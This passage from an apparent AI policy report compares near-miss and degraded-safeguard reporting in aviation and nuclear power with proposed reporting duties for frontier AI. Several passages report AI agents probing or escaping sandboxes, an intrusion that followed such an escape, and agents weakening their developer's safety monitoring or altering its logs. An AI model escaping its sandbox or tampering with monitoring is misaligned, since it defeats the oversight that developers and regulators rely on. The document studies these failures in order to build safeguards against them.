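| 0.001 | 0.012 | 83 years |
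| 0.01 | 0.12 | 8 years |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 20 months |

Almost all the uncertainty comes from q, which has a fiftyfold range. A count of twelve in one year is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 21 a year, a little over a threefold range.

Regulators also cannot estimate q, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, well enough just by counting. After three years, they would have 36 near misses and no catastrophes. By the rule of three, q could then be as high as 3/36, or about 0.083. At twelve near misses a year, that allows for up to one catastrophe a year, the same upper bound they would get from three years without a catastrophe and no near-miss reports. Counting near misses therefore does not lower the bound. To lower it, someone has to examine each event to see which safeguards were still working.

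The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), an expert committee's report on how industries use such warnings, calls this decomposition. Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox, and two more safeguards would have to fail before it could do catastrophic damage. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail, q, is 0.01. But if a single weakness tends to defeat both, so that the second fails half the time when the first has failed, q is 0.05. Precursor reports can expose a mistaken assumption of independence, because safeguards with a common weakness will fail together more often than analysts predicted. US nuclear regulators use such methods to score plant events, but they have detailed models of the plants.

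Reports can also be useful when nobody knows q, the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If engineers remove the causes of half the near misses, and q stays the same for the rest, the rate of catastrophes halves whether q is 0.001 or 0.05. A precursor may also reveal a way of failing that no one had considered. The committee adds that precursors are often easier to investigate than accidents, since the equipment is intact and witnesses have less to fear from talking.

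In two cases from the 1970s, a company learned from a near miss but didn't warn others who faced the same hazard. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop near Washington. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, operators at another nuclear plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had misread the signals from a stuck relief valve and recovered in time. The plant's management documented the event but didn't share the lesson outside the company.

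These cases are good evidence that companies should share near misses with each other, not only investigate them internally. They are weaker evidence of how often a warning is followed by an accident, because investigators found them by working backwards from disasters and nobody counted the similar warnings that were not followed by one.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small mishaps foreshadow large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that injure nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They often infer that the layers have common causes, so preventing the incidents at the bottom will also prevent deaths.

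*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reviews the dispute over Heinrich's ratio of minor to severe accidents. Heinrich's original data are no longer accessible, so nobody can check the ratio, and a healthcare study found no fixed ratio. The safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser events. Studies also conflict on whether minor and severe events share causes. Wright and van der Schaaf found that the causes were consistent, while Saloniemi and Oksanen found that they were distinct.

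Yorio and Moore tested part of the theory on US mines, and *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reinterpreted the results for the industry. The researchers followed 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. Each additional near miss raised the likelihood of a fatal accident by 8 percent. Busier mines have more incidents of every kind, so the researchers adjusted for hours worked, which reduced the figure to 2 percent, still statistically significant. After the same adjustment, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the likelihood by 37 percent, while the effect of lesser injuries was no longer significant.

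Near misses predicted deaths, though weakly. It is less clear that they predicted which kinds of accident would be fatal. Roof falls made up 73 percent of the near misses but caused only 9 percent of the deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29 percent of the deaths and 0.4 percent of the near misses.

Part of that mismatch probably comes from the reporting rule. Mines must report certain events even when no one is injured, including unplanned roof falls, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. The list doesn't include a truck almost hitting a miner, so the absence of such near misses from the figures doesn't show that they don't happen. An AI law with a fixed list of reportable near misses could fail in the same way, collecting many reports about dangers that are easy to define and few about the ones that kill people.

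The study also provides little evidence about catastrophes. The researchers recorded only whether a mine had a fatal accident in a given year, so the 2010 explosion that killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine counted the same as a single death. This was a sensible choice statistically, because one disaster could have distorted the results, but a law on catastrophic risk is concerned with such disasters.

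The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as an event that would have led to serious harm had a few conditions been slightly different. Such an event shares most of its causes with the accident almost by definition. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a sandbox has already completed part of a route to a catastrophic cyberattack. Regulators would learn nothing about bioweapons from a chatbot's bad cooking advice, however often it happens. The case for reporting precursors therefore does not depend on Heinrich's ratio or his claim about minor mishaps in general.

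### Near misses that look like successes

Even a true precursor can mislead observers, because it shows both that something went wrong and that the system survived, and the survival may reassure them.

Insulating foam regularly broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the orbiter. Cameras recorded such strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Engineers at first treated the strikes as a warning, but as shuttles kept returning safely, NASA managers came to regard foam loss as inevitable and an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this drift the normalization of deviance. In 2003, ten years after risk analysts had concluded that the danger deserved attention, foam pierced Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry.

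NASA should have taken little comfort from about 65 missions with harmless strikes. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with a nearly 5 percent chance of disaster on each mission with a strike.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with an agent that repeatedly probes its sandbox but fails to escape. Its engineers might conclude that the sandbox works, and they might be right. An agency that received reports of these incidents would have no launch date to meet, but it could also become complacent after reading hundreds of harmless ones.

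### The argument in AI policy

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observes that public incident databases largely record tangible harm and do not track near misses or vulnerabilities. It proposes that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "both inefficient and unsafe" to wait for severe failures before updating controls, but it proposes that organisations set up their own reporting channels, which they could do without a law. There is also a precedent in banking, where the Basel II rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

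The California report's chapter on evidence says that policy should not wait for observed harm. But its chapter on reporting recommends starting with narrow criteria "built around a tightly defined set of harms", because systems in other fields that collected too much have made useful reports hard to find. The agency receiving the reports would then review them and widen the criteria if necessary.

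SB 53 adopted the narrow start but not the regular review. The recommendation itself also has a weakness, because it relies on the agency learning from incoming reports, and a trigger limited to catastrophic harm may produce none for years. The review would then have to draw on other sources, such as published accounts of near misses.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) goes much further. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then discovers that the model is guiding someone through an attack on an electricity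 substation. The developer would have to report this whether or not the attack succeeds.

This trigger is attractive because the developer does much of the difficult analysis in advance. An engineer on duty does not have to decide whether an event "could plausibly" lead to a catastrophe, which the OECD's definition would require. The written case also lists the safeguards and assumptions on which q depends, so an event that undermines one of them is a reason to revise q upwards.

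But the developer writes the claims that determine what it must later report, and Ortega concedes that this rewards making as few claims as possible. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims bring back some of the vagueness he wanted to remove, and he does not say how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" one. His proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, though he says it could extend to internal use. As written, it would have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test.

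### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows q for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, so even the number of precursors is unknown. An agency that used near-miss reports to estimate the yearly probability of catastrophe would mostly be guessing. It could still use the reports to rank events by how many safeguards remained, and to press developers to repair the safeguards that failed.

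AI models also change between events, so a near miss involving last year's model may provide little information about its successor. Ortega notes that OpenAI's risk ratings for its frontier systems rose from low to medium in about seven months. The National Academy of Engineering's committee warned that it may be impossible to define reportable precursors precisely while a technology is immature.

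Rapid change weakens the case for waiting even more, however. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, so if only the current models are relevant, only the months since their release count. Four months without a catastrophe give an upper bound of nine catastrophes a year. That is far higher than anyone believes, so such a short record provides almost no useful information about the risk. Near misses may at least occur while a model is still in use. Many also expose faults in the systems around the model, which may remain after it is replaced. For example, a later model could have used the same flaw that let OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox.

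The last objection is that a near-miss mandate would come before the evidence that justifies it. The committee "firmly believes" that precursor programmes can be, and often are, cost-effective, but it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of them, even for industries with decades of experience. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the US would cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits are probably much larger.

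Supporters usually reply that a reporting duty produces the missing evidence and restricts developers far less than a ban or a licence would. That is a good reason to try one, but it could justify keeping any reporting rule indefinitely, so a legislature that accepts it should also set a date to check whether the reports led anyone to fix anything. A duty to report near misses will not help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe. In that case, only a report of the hazard, such as a newly discovered capability, could have come in time.

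## Near-miss reporting in aviation

Near-miss reporting is voluntary in most of the US industries that Wei and Heim studied. In European aviation, by contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has required pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and their employers to report dangerous events since November 2015, even when nobody was hurt. It also sets up a voluntary channel for reporting hazards.

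The regulation defines an "occurrence" as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" them. On its own, this definition is about as vague as the OECD's "could plausibly lead". The reporting duty is workable because the European Commission has listed the specific events it covers.

### A loss of separation

Suppose two airliners, each carrying 150 passengers, are flying over France under radar control. Controllers there must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller confuses two call signs and tells the wrong crew to climb. The aircraft come within 2 miles horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other before their collision-avoidance systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews comply, and the aircraft pass safely.

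The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that must be reported, and this event matches several entries. One is a "separation minima infringement", which a footnote defines as aircraft not keeping the prescribed distances. Others cover call-sign confusion and any instruction from a collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. The controller must report the event because the rule required 5 miles and the radar recorded 2. Nobody has to decide whether the aircraft could have collided, and the duty to report applies even though the last safeguard worked as designed.

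Some airspace has no prescribed separation distances. The list covers it with a separate entry, "inadequate separation", which applies when aircraft seemed to pass too close for the pilots to ensure safety. This entry relies on someone's judgement because there is no set distance to check against.

Many entries are plain facts, such as a rejected take-off, a bird strike or any use of oxygen by the crew. But the list is partly open-ended. Several entries apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" someone. One covers any occurrence in which human performance could have contributed to an accident, a counterfactual test with almost no limits. A few cover hazards found before anything has gone wrong, such as serious cracks that a mechanic discovers during maintenance.

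### From the cockpit to the central repository

The duty to report falls first on individuals. In the example, the controller and both captains each have 72 hours from learning of the event to report it, normally to their own employers. Each employer then has 72 hours from learning of it to send the details to the national aviation authority, or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) if EASA certified the company. The authorities could therefore wait almost six days for the first report.

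Two airlines and the air traffic service now each have to report the same event. If one of them fails to report it, the others' reports will probably reveal the omission. A controller who deliberately fails to report would also lose the legal protection that the regulation gives to people named in reports.

The employers must then look for the hazard behind the event. If an employer's analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it has 30 days from the first notification to send the authority its preliminary findings and any action it plans to take. In principle, the final findings are due within three months. If the authority considers the response inadequate, it must make sure the employer does more. The preliminary and final findings match the two-stage reporting that Wei and Heim suggest for severe AI incidents.

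National authorities store the reports in their own databases and must copy each one to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it. Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU can access the repository. United Airlines had no such channel for sharing reports in 1974, when one of its crews narrowly missed the mountain that TWA Flight 514 later hit.

### Scoring a near miss

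Each report in these databases must include a risk classification. The company may propose one, but the authority reviews it and applies a common method, the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scheme, which scores an event by the accident it might have become, not its actual outcome.

The first axis is severity. The analyst identifies the most likely type of accident and how many people it could have killed, then uses a table to convert these into a letter. A mid-air collision that could have killed more than 100 people gets an X, the highest category.

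The second axis is probability, meaning how close the event came to that accident. The scheme lists eight barriers, from aircraft design to luck, in the order they would normally prevent an accident, and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event, then adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers do not count because the event had already got past them. Another table converts the total into a number from 0 to 9, with 0 for an accident that happened.

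In the example, the warning system prevented the collision, which counts for 3 points. Two later barriers remained, each weighted at 1. One of the crews might have seen the other aircraft and swerved, which the scheme calls "late recovery", or the aircraft might have missed each other by chance, which it includes under "protections". The total of 5 converts to a score of 3, so the event is an X3. The table shows how the score would change if something else had prevented the collision.

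| What prevented the collision | Weights added | Score | Risk level | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed and turned one aircraft | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Elevated | 100 |
| The collision-avoidance systems | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | Elevated | 1,000 |
| One crew saw the other aircraft and swerved | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | High | 100,000 |
| Luck alone | 1 | X1 | High | 100,000 |
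| Nothing (the aircraft collided) | 0 | X0 | High | 1,000,000 |

The numerical values let analysts add up events and compare kinds of danger. Each step is a factor of ten, so ten X3 events count as much as one X2.

That makes the result sensitive to small judgements. If the two aircraft were in thick cloud, the analyst might decide that neither crew could have seen the other in time and count late recovery as failed. The total would fall from 5 to 4, and the event would become an X2, which has ten times the numerical value and belongs in the high-risk category. The scheme gives everyone the same way to estimate q, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, but q remains uncertain, and the regulation offers no accident data to justify the weights.

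But disagreement about the score does not affect whether anyone has to report. The controller reports because the distance was too small, and someone with more time and information later works out how bad it could have been. A law that applied its severity threshold to possible harm would reverse this order, because the company would have to estimate what might have happened before it knew whether it had to report.

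### Voluntary reports and just culture

No list can include everything that worries workers. A controller might notice that two daily flights have similar call signs before anyone has confused them. The regulation therefore also requires companies and authorities to run voluntary systems, which accept events not on the list and anything the person reporting perceives as an actual or potential hazard. Reporting is voluntary only for the individual. Once the controller has reported the call signs, the employer must pass the report on if it may involve a safety risk. European law requires companies to report some hazards without requiring them to search for every hazard.

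Broad reporting also requires people to report their own mistakes, as the controller who confused the call signs would. The regulation addresses this through "just culture", the principle that front-line staff should not face punishment for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Governments must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learned about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies.

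Those protections are weaker in practice. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) identified 11 member states that had failed to designate a body to enforce them. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had one.

### The American alternative

The United States also requires reports of accidents and some serious incidents, but its best-known near-miss reporting system is voluntary. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a way to share warnings between airlines. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that could punish them. It asked the space agency NASA, which has no enforcement role in aviation, to run the system instead.

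The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone can send a report about anything, however minor. An analyst removes details that could identify the sender, and NASA alerts the responsible organisation if the report suggests a hazard that needs fixing. The FAA pays for the system and offers incentives to use it, mainly protection from penalties for unintentional violations.

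If the event in the European example had happened over Ohio, the two captains could have reported it to NASA, but their reports would not have started a 30-day deadline for their airlines to explain it. NASA could have warned the FAA about the similar call signs but could not have made anyone change them.

Incentives to report affect whether a voluntary system could replace a mandate elsewhere. A pilot who has broken a rule can help protect their licence by reporting it. A railway company has less to gain, which may be why so few joined the voluntary scheme for US railways. An AI developer that finds its agent misbehaving is more like the railway company, since a regulator is unlikely to learn of the event unless the developer reports it.

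### Volumes and what they mean

Both systems receive many reports. The European Commission counted 291,458 reports transferred to the central repository in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2015, the year the regulation began to apply. These came from EASA and 31 countries, including Switzerland, Norway and Iceland. NASA's system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025 (AIN, 2025), or about 132,000 a year.

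The totals do not fairly compare mandatory and voluntary reporting. The European figure includes voluntary reports, and because many countries store both kinds together, the Commission could not say how many of each it had. In either system, several people may also report the same event. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports and controllers sent 266, a difference that reflects who chooses to report at least as much as where hazards occur.

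Trends in the number of reports are hard to interpret too. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, attributes the rise in reports it has received since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture, more commercial traffic and the disruption of GPS signals near conflicts. Only the GPS disruption clearly means that flying has become more dangerous. When reports to a programme run by the US Air Charter Safety Foundation fell in 2025, the foundation listed better safety as a possible reason but warned that fewer employees might be taking part.

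### What the reports changed

The most convincing evidence for near-miss reporting concerns specific safety changes. NASA says its reporting system played a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. It also traces the origins of the collision-avoidance system to these reports, so earlier near-miss reports may have helped prevent the collision in the example. However, NASA is describing its own programme, and other people also worked on these changes. By April 2026, NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

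European regulators use reports mainly to find patterns. FOCA uses them to learn where in Swiss airspace aircraft come too close and how serious the events are. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026) explains that EASA combines the central repository with accident recommendations, expert advice and other data to produce a ranked list of safety problems. The list informs a European safety plan. A single event does not usually add a new entry to the list. Because EASA draws on so many sources, it is difficult to show that a given action would not have happened without the reports.

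The law required the Commission to evaluate the regulation by November 2020, including its contribution to reducing accidents and deaths. The evaluators used the trend up to 2015 to forecast what would have happened without the regulation, then compared the forecast with what did happen. Countries filed more reports than forecast, and the reports were about 10 percent more complete.

The evaluators found much weaker evidence that these reports led to action. National authorities said collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. The supporting study found that this workload and the vague meaning of "analysis" had limited the number of corrective actions by member states. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they sent them. Fewer than half of the participants said their analyses had led to preventive or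 corrective action, though almost all used them for things like staff training.

According to the evaluation, the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 after it. But the rate had been falling since 2014, before the reporting duty applied, and many companies already had to analyse safety events under other rules. The Commission said it could draw "no firm conclusions" about whether the regulation had reduced accidents, although it thought the regulation had probably helped. It was less cautious in its news item, which announced that the evaluation "found that it has contributed" to safer aviation (European Commission, 2021).

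The evaluation also estimates that the benefits were 1.14 times the costs. This margin is thin, given that the evaluation could not establish how many accidents, if any, the regulation had prevented.

Better statistics might not settle the matter, because fatal accidents are so rare. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 15 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but deaths, including people on the ground, rose from 271 to 453. Judging a safety policy by those two years would give opposite answers depending on whether one counted accidents or deaths.

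Airline safety has improved over the long term. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes the head of the airlines' trade association, who puts the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025. But airlines also bought better aircraft and improved their training, and investigators continued to learn from crashes. Near-miss reporting is one part of a system that works very well. Nobody has measured how much of that success is due to reporting, and NASA itself calls the number of accidents that reporting has prevented "unknowable".

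### Aviation's methods applied to AI

An AI regulator could likewise separate reporting from scoring. Under a European-style list, the company in the earlier hospital example would have to report the command to delete the treatment schedule even if its own permission check had blocked it. Nobody would first have to decide whether the command was a near miss. An analyst would then give the event a low risk score if several strong safeguards remained and a high one if only a lucky backup had saved the schedule. The regulator would first need to agree on the safeguards and their order, and AI developers have no common set like aviation's eight barriers.

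The list itself is harder to copy. A loss of separation is easy to define because a public authority sets the minimum distance, radar measures it, and every airline in the same airspace must keep to it. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the boundary of a sandbox. A law could list an agent reaching the internet from inside a sandbox as a reportable event, since it is clear whether that happened. But developers set their own boundaries, while airlines cannot avoid reporting by choosing a smaller separation distance. A developer that gave its agents internet access from the start would have no escape to report.

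Other AI dangers have no measurable boundary. If a chatbot gives someone part of the instructions for making a pathogen, there is no accepted unit for measuring how close the conversation came to disaster. An entry for such events would have to rely on judgement, as the entry for "inadequate separation" does. AI near misses also tend to have fewer witnesses. Two crews and a controller saw the aircraft come too close, but an agent's failed attempt to leave a sandbox may appear only in the developer's logs.

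European aviation's reporting rules are still being adapted to drones, a newer technology. The 2021 evaluation noted that the list might need changes to suit drones and expressed confidence that the Commission could make them in good time. In June 2026, Poralla's slides still described an annex for drones as coming "soon". For the simplest drones, which need neither a certificate nor a declaration, the reporting regulation applies only if the event kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft, so it doesn't cover a near miss that involves no crewed aircraft.

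## Reporting of degraded safety conditions at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must file reports even when nothing has happened, if a safeguard turns out to be missing or too weak to rely on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, includes one such report in its list *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*. The Callaway plant in Missouri filed it in October 2024, after one of its two control room cooling systems had been out of service at the same time as an emergency diesel generator that backs up the other. The entry mentions no blackout and no overheating. Callaway had to report because its licence did not allow it to operate with both out at once.

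In the scale that Wei and Heim use, a plant running in this state is a "situation", one step before a near miss.

### The two reporting rules

*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) requires plants to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by telephone, and *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires written reports. A plant must call within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four hours of starting a shutdown its licence requires. Plants must report the conditions below even if no accident has begun.

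| What the plant finds | Telephone notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|
| The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded | 8 hours | 60 days |
| The plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| A fault could have stopped a system from performing a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor | 8 hours, if the fault still exists when found | 60 days |
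| The plant operated in a way its technical specifications prohibit | Not for this reason alone | 60 days |
| A single cause disabled independent pieces of safety equipment | Not for this reason alone | 60 days |
| The plant largely lost its ability to assess an emergency or communicate about it | 8 hours | Not for this reason alone |

The main barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel with its piping, and the containment building. An unanalysed condition is one that the plant's safety studies did not cover, such as two sets of safety cables running through the same room, where one fire could destroy both.

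The test in the third row is counterfactual, like the OECD's "could plausibly lead" to harm, but narrower. An engineer has to decide only whether a particular system could have failed at a particular job, not whether anyone would have been hurt. A single broken component also does not have to be reported under this criterion if redundant equipment in the same system was available to do the work.

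Applying the terms "seriously" and "significantly" still requires judgement. The NRC adopted these rules in 1983, and in September 2024 it published a supplement (LaFlamme, 2024) to clarify its guidance on degraded and unanalysed conditions.

Applying the fourth row takes much less judgement. A plant's technical specifications are the part of its licence that lists the equipment it must keep working, how often it must test that equipment, and how long the plant may run without it. If the plant may run for 72 hours without a pump and the pump is broken for 80, the plant must report it.

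Written reports are due within 60 days of discovery. The deadlines for telephone reports start from the "occurrence", which suits a sudden shutdown better than a crack that has been growing for years.

### What has changed since 2000

Until the NRC amended both rules in 2000, plants had to report any condition outside their design basis, the engineering assumptions behind the licence. The amendments were meant to remove what NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) calls unnecessary burden from events "of little or no safety significance". Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, recommended keeping conditions outside the design basis reportable only if they were significant under another criterion. NRC's *Production and utilization facilities; domestic licensing*,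 a notice from before the last major revision, gives plants only 30 days to submit a written report.

In 2018 the nuclear industry petitioned the NRC to drop telephone notices for everything short of an emergency. When the NRC (2021) took up the petition, industry commenters said that losing the notices would not hurt their organisations, while other commenters valued the notices for keeping the public informed.

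The regulatory overhaul of 2025 and 2026 has not yet changed the deadlines. In July 2026 the telephone rule still had its 2023 text and the written-report rule its 2007 text. In September, under an executive order to modernise its regulations, the NRC proposed to update the reporting of nonemergency events (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule, so the requirements for telephone notices may change next year. The NRC kept the written report in Part 53, an alternative licensing framework that it published in March 2026. Under the eCFR text, the report is still due within 60 days, and a breach of technical specifications still triggers one.

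### Calculating how close a plant came

The NRC uses the reports to help it respond to emergencies and to pass operating experience back to plants. It also uses them in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which has run since 1979. For an event, such as a lost connection to the power grid, analysts calculate the probability of core damage, meaning that the reactor fuel overheats and starts to melt, given that event and whatever equipment had failed. For a condition, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts an event or condition as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

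Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators. During a monthly test one fails to start, and engineers find that a fuel valve has been stuck for 30 days. The technical specifications allow only three days with one generator out, so the plant must submit a written report. It does not have to report a lost safety function by telephone, because the other generator was available.

The figures here are invented. The plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, and each of its two backup generators fails 5 percent of the time when needed. If both fail, there is a 10 percent chance that the crew cannot restore power before the fuel is damaged.

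- With both generators in service, the yearly rate of core damage from this cause is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 7.5 in a million.
- With one generator stuck, it is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 150 in a million.
- The difference, 142.5 in a million a year, lasted 30 days out of 365, which adds about 12 in a million.

The stuck valve therefore became a precursor after about two and a half days. If the same poor maintenance had affected both generators, giving the second a 30 percent chance of failing, the result would have been about 73 in a million. This is why the rule has a separate criterion for single causes that disable independent equipment.

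The written report is designed to support this kind of analysis. It must give the cause of each failure if known, how the plant discovered it, how long it then took to return the equipment to service, and which other systems could have done the same job. As in European aviation, events are scored after they are reported.

The NRC expects 563 telephone worksheets a year from all types of facilities it licenses, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026). Power reactors also file a few hundred written reports a year, and in the 2010s the analysts typically found about a dozen precursors among them. Most reports therefore concern conditions that added very little risk, but an analyst can sort a few hundred by hand.

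### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had recovered from a stuck relief valve before Three Mile Island, were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. They found a cavity about the size of a football beside one nozzle. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and corroded through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on emergency cooling systems that also had problems. NRC analysts later put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, some 6,000 times the precursor threshold. As of the early 2020s, they had not found any later event to be a significant precursor.

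The plant had probably been leaking for years, in breach of its licence, because its technical specifications prohibited operating with any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary. Applying that rule depended on somebody finding the source of the leak. Nobody had traced it to the lid, so the 60-day reporting period had not started. The specifications also capped leakage from unknown sources at one gallon a minute, which the plant could measure, but that limit was too loose to catch this leak, which stayed well below it.

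Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns but had not removed them all. In another warning sign, rust-coloured particles repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and workers replaced the filters each time. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous nozzle cracks, the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but accepted a delay until February. The owner, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency about past inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

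A duty to report degraded conditions therefore depends on inspections that find them. Within weeks of workers finding the cavity, the NRC was asking operators of similar reactors about the condition of their own lids. It could not do so earlier because the deposits hid the cavity. Technical specifications require regular tests, which make it harder for an operator to remain unaware of a problem. Inspectors are another check, but NRC staff have proposed cutting yearly inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

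### Degraded conditions in AI

The nuclear criterion in the last row of the table transfers most directly to AI. An AI company whose monitoring software stops working while its agents keep running has lost much of its ability to recognise an emergency, as a plant does when its control room instruments fail. A sandbox with a hole in it resembles a degraded barrier. A filter that stops blocking requests for help with a pathogen has lost a safety function, though by the nuclear rule's logic the company would not have to report the failure if an independent filter was still catching the same requests. Independence would be hard to establish, because two filters built on the same model may both miss the same disguised request.

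Companies also switch safeguards off on purpose, as OpenAI did with its models' cyber filters before the Hugging Face intrusion. The nuclear rules exempt plants from reporting safety systems that start up as part of a planned test, and an AI law could similarly exempt companies from reporting safeguards they disable for a test. But disabling a safeguard makes a company rely more heavily on whatever safeguards remain, which in OpenAI's case was the sandbox.

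The sandbox had an unknown flaw, so OpenAI was in roughly the position of Davis-Besse before March 2002. A requirement to report degraded conditions would have produced no report until someone at OpenAI found the flaw. It might have helped if the law had also required regular tests of the sandbox, or if the company had traced the irregular activity it detected in May.

Unlike diesel generators, AI safeguards can also be interfered with by the system they guard against. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. If a company checks its monitoring only through logs that its agents can alter, it may not discover that the monitoring is degraded. It could instead insert known violations at random and check that the monitoring catches them, much as a nuclear plant tests its diesel generators by starting them every month.

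### Degraded compared with what

Callaway's operators could tell that they had something to report because the plant's licence specified which equipment had to work. An AI law that required reports of "degraded safeguards" without specifying the required safeguards would leave each company to decide which ones it was supposed to have. A company that did no monitoring would then have no degraded monitoring to report.

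Published safety frameworks are the obvious candidate, since California already requires large frontier developers to write and follow one. These frameworks mostly describe which kinds of protection each dangerous capability calls for. A framework might promise strong monitoring for models that can carry out cyberattacks, but an engineer dealing with a monitoring outage would need something closer to a technical specification. For example, it might require the monitor to review every action by agents with internet access, and require the agents to stop if the monitor is down for more than an hour. Publishing that much detail could help attackers, so the company might have to file it confidentially.

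Ortega, who uses the NRC's incident rules as one of his models, would take the baseline from the developer's national security case. That could work if the case listed the safeguards it relied on. For example, a claim that the company will detect an attack is weaker whenever the detector is off, even if no one attacks.

The nuclear rule excuses a plant from reporting a prohibited condition if, before anyone discovered it, the plant's technical specifications changed so that it was no longer prohibited. The exception is fairly safe for reactors because the NRC has to approve the change. An AI developer can revise its own framework, so the same exception would let it relax a requirement, later discover that it had been violating the old one, and not have to report the violation. Requiring an agency to approve every revision would close the gap, but developers change their safeguards far more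 often than nuclear plants replace equipment such as pumps. A simpler rule would judge each condition by the version of the framework in force when the condition arose.

The baseline should also be short. The NRC's experience with the design basis suggests that if every departure from a long document is reportable, many reports will be trivial. Listing only the few safeguards that keep a model from causing a catastrophe would lead to fewer reports and fewer disputes.
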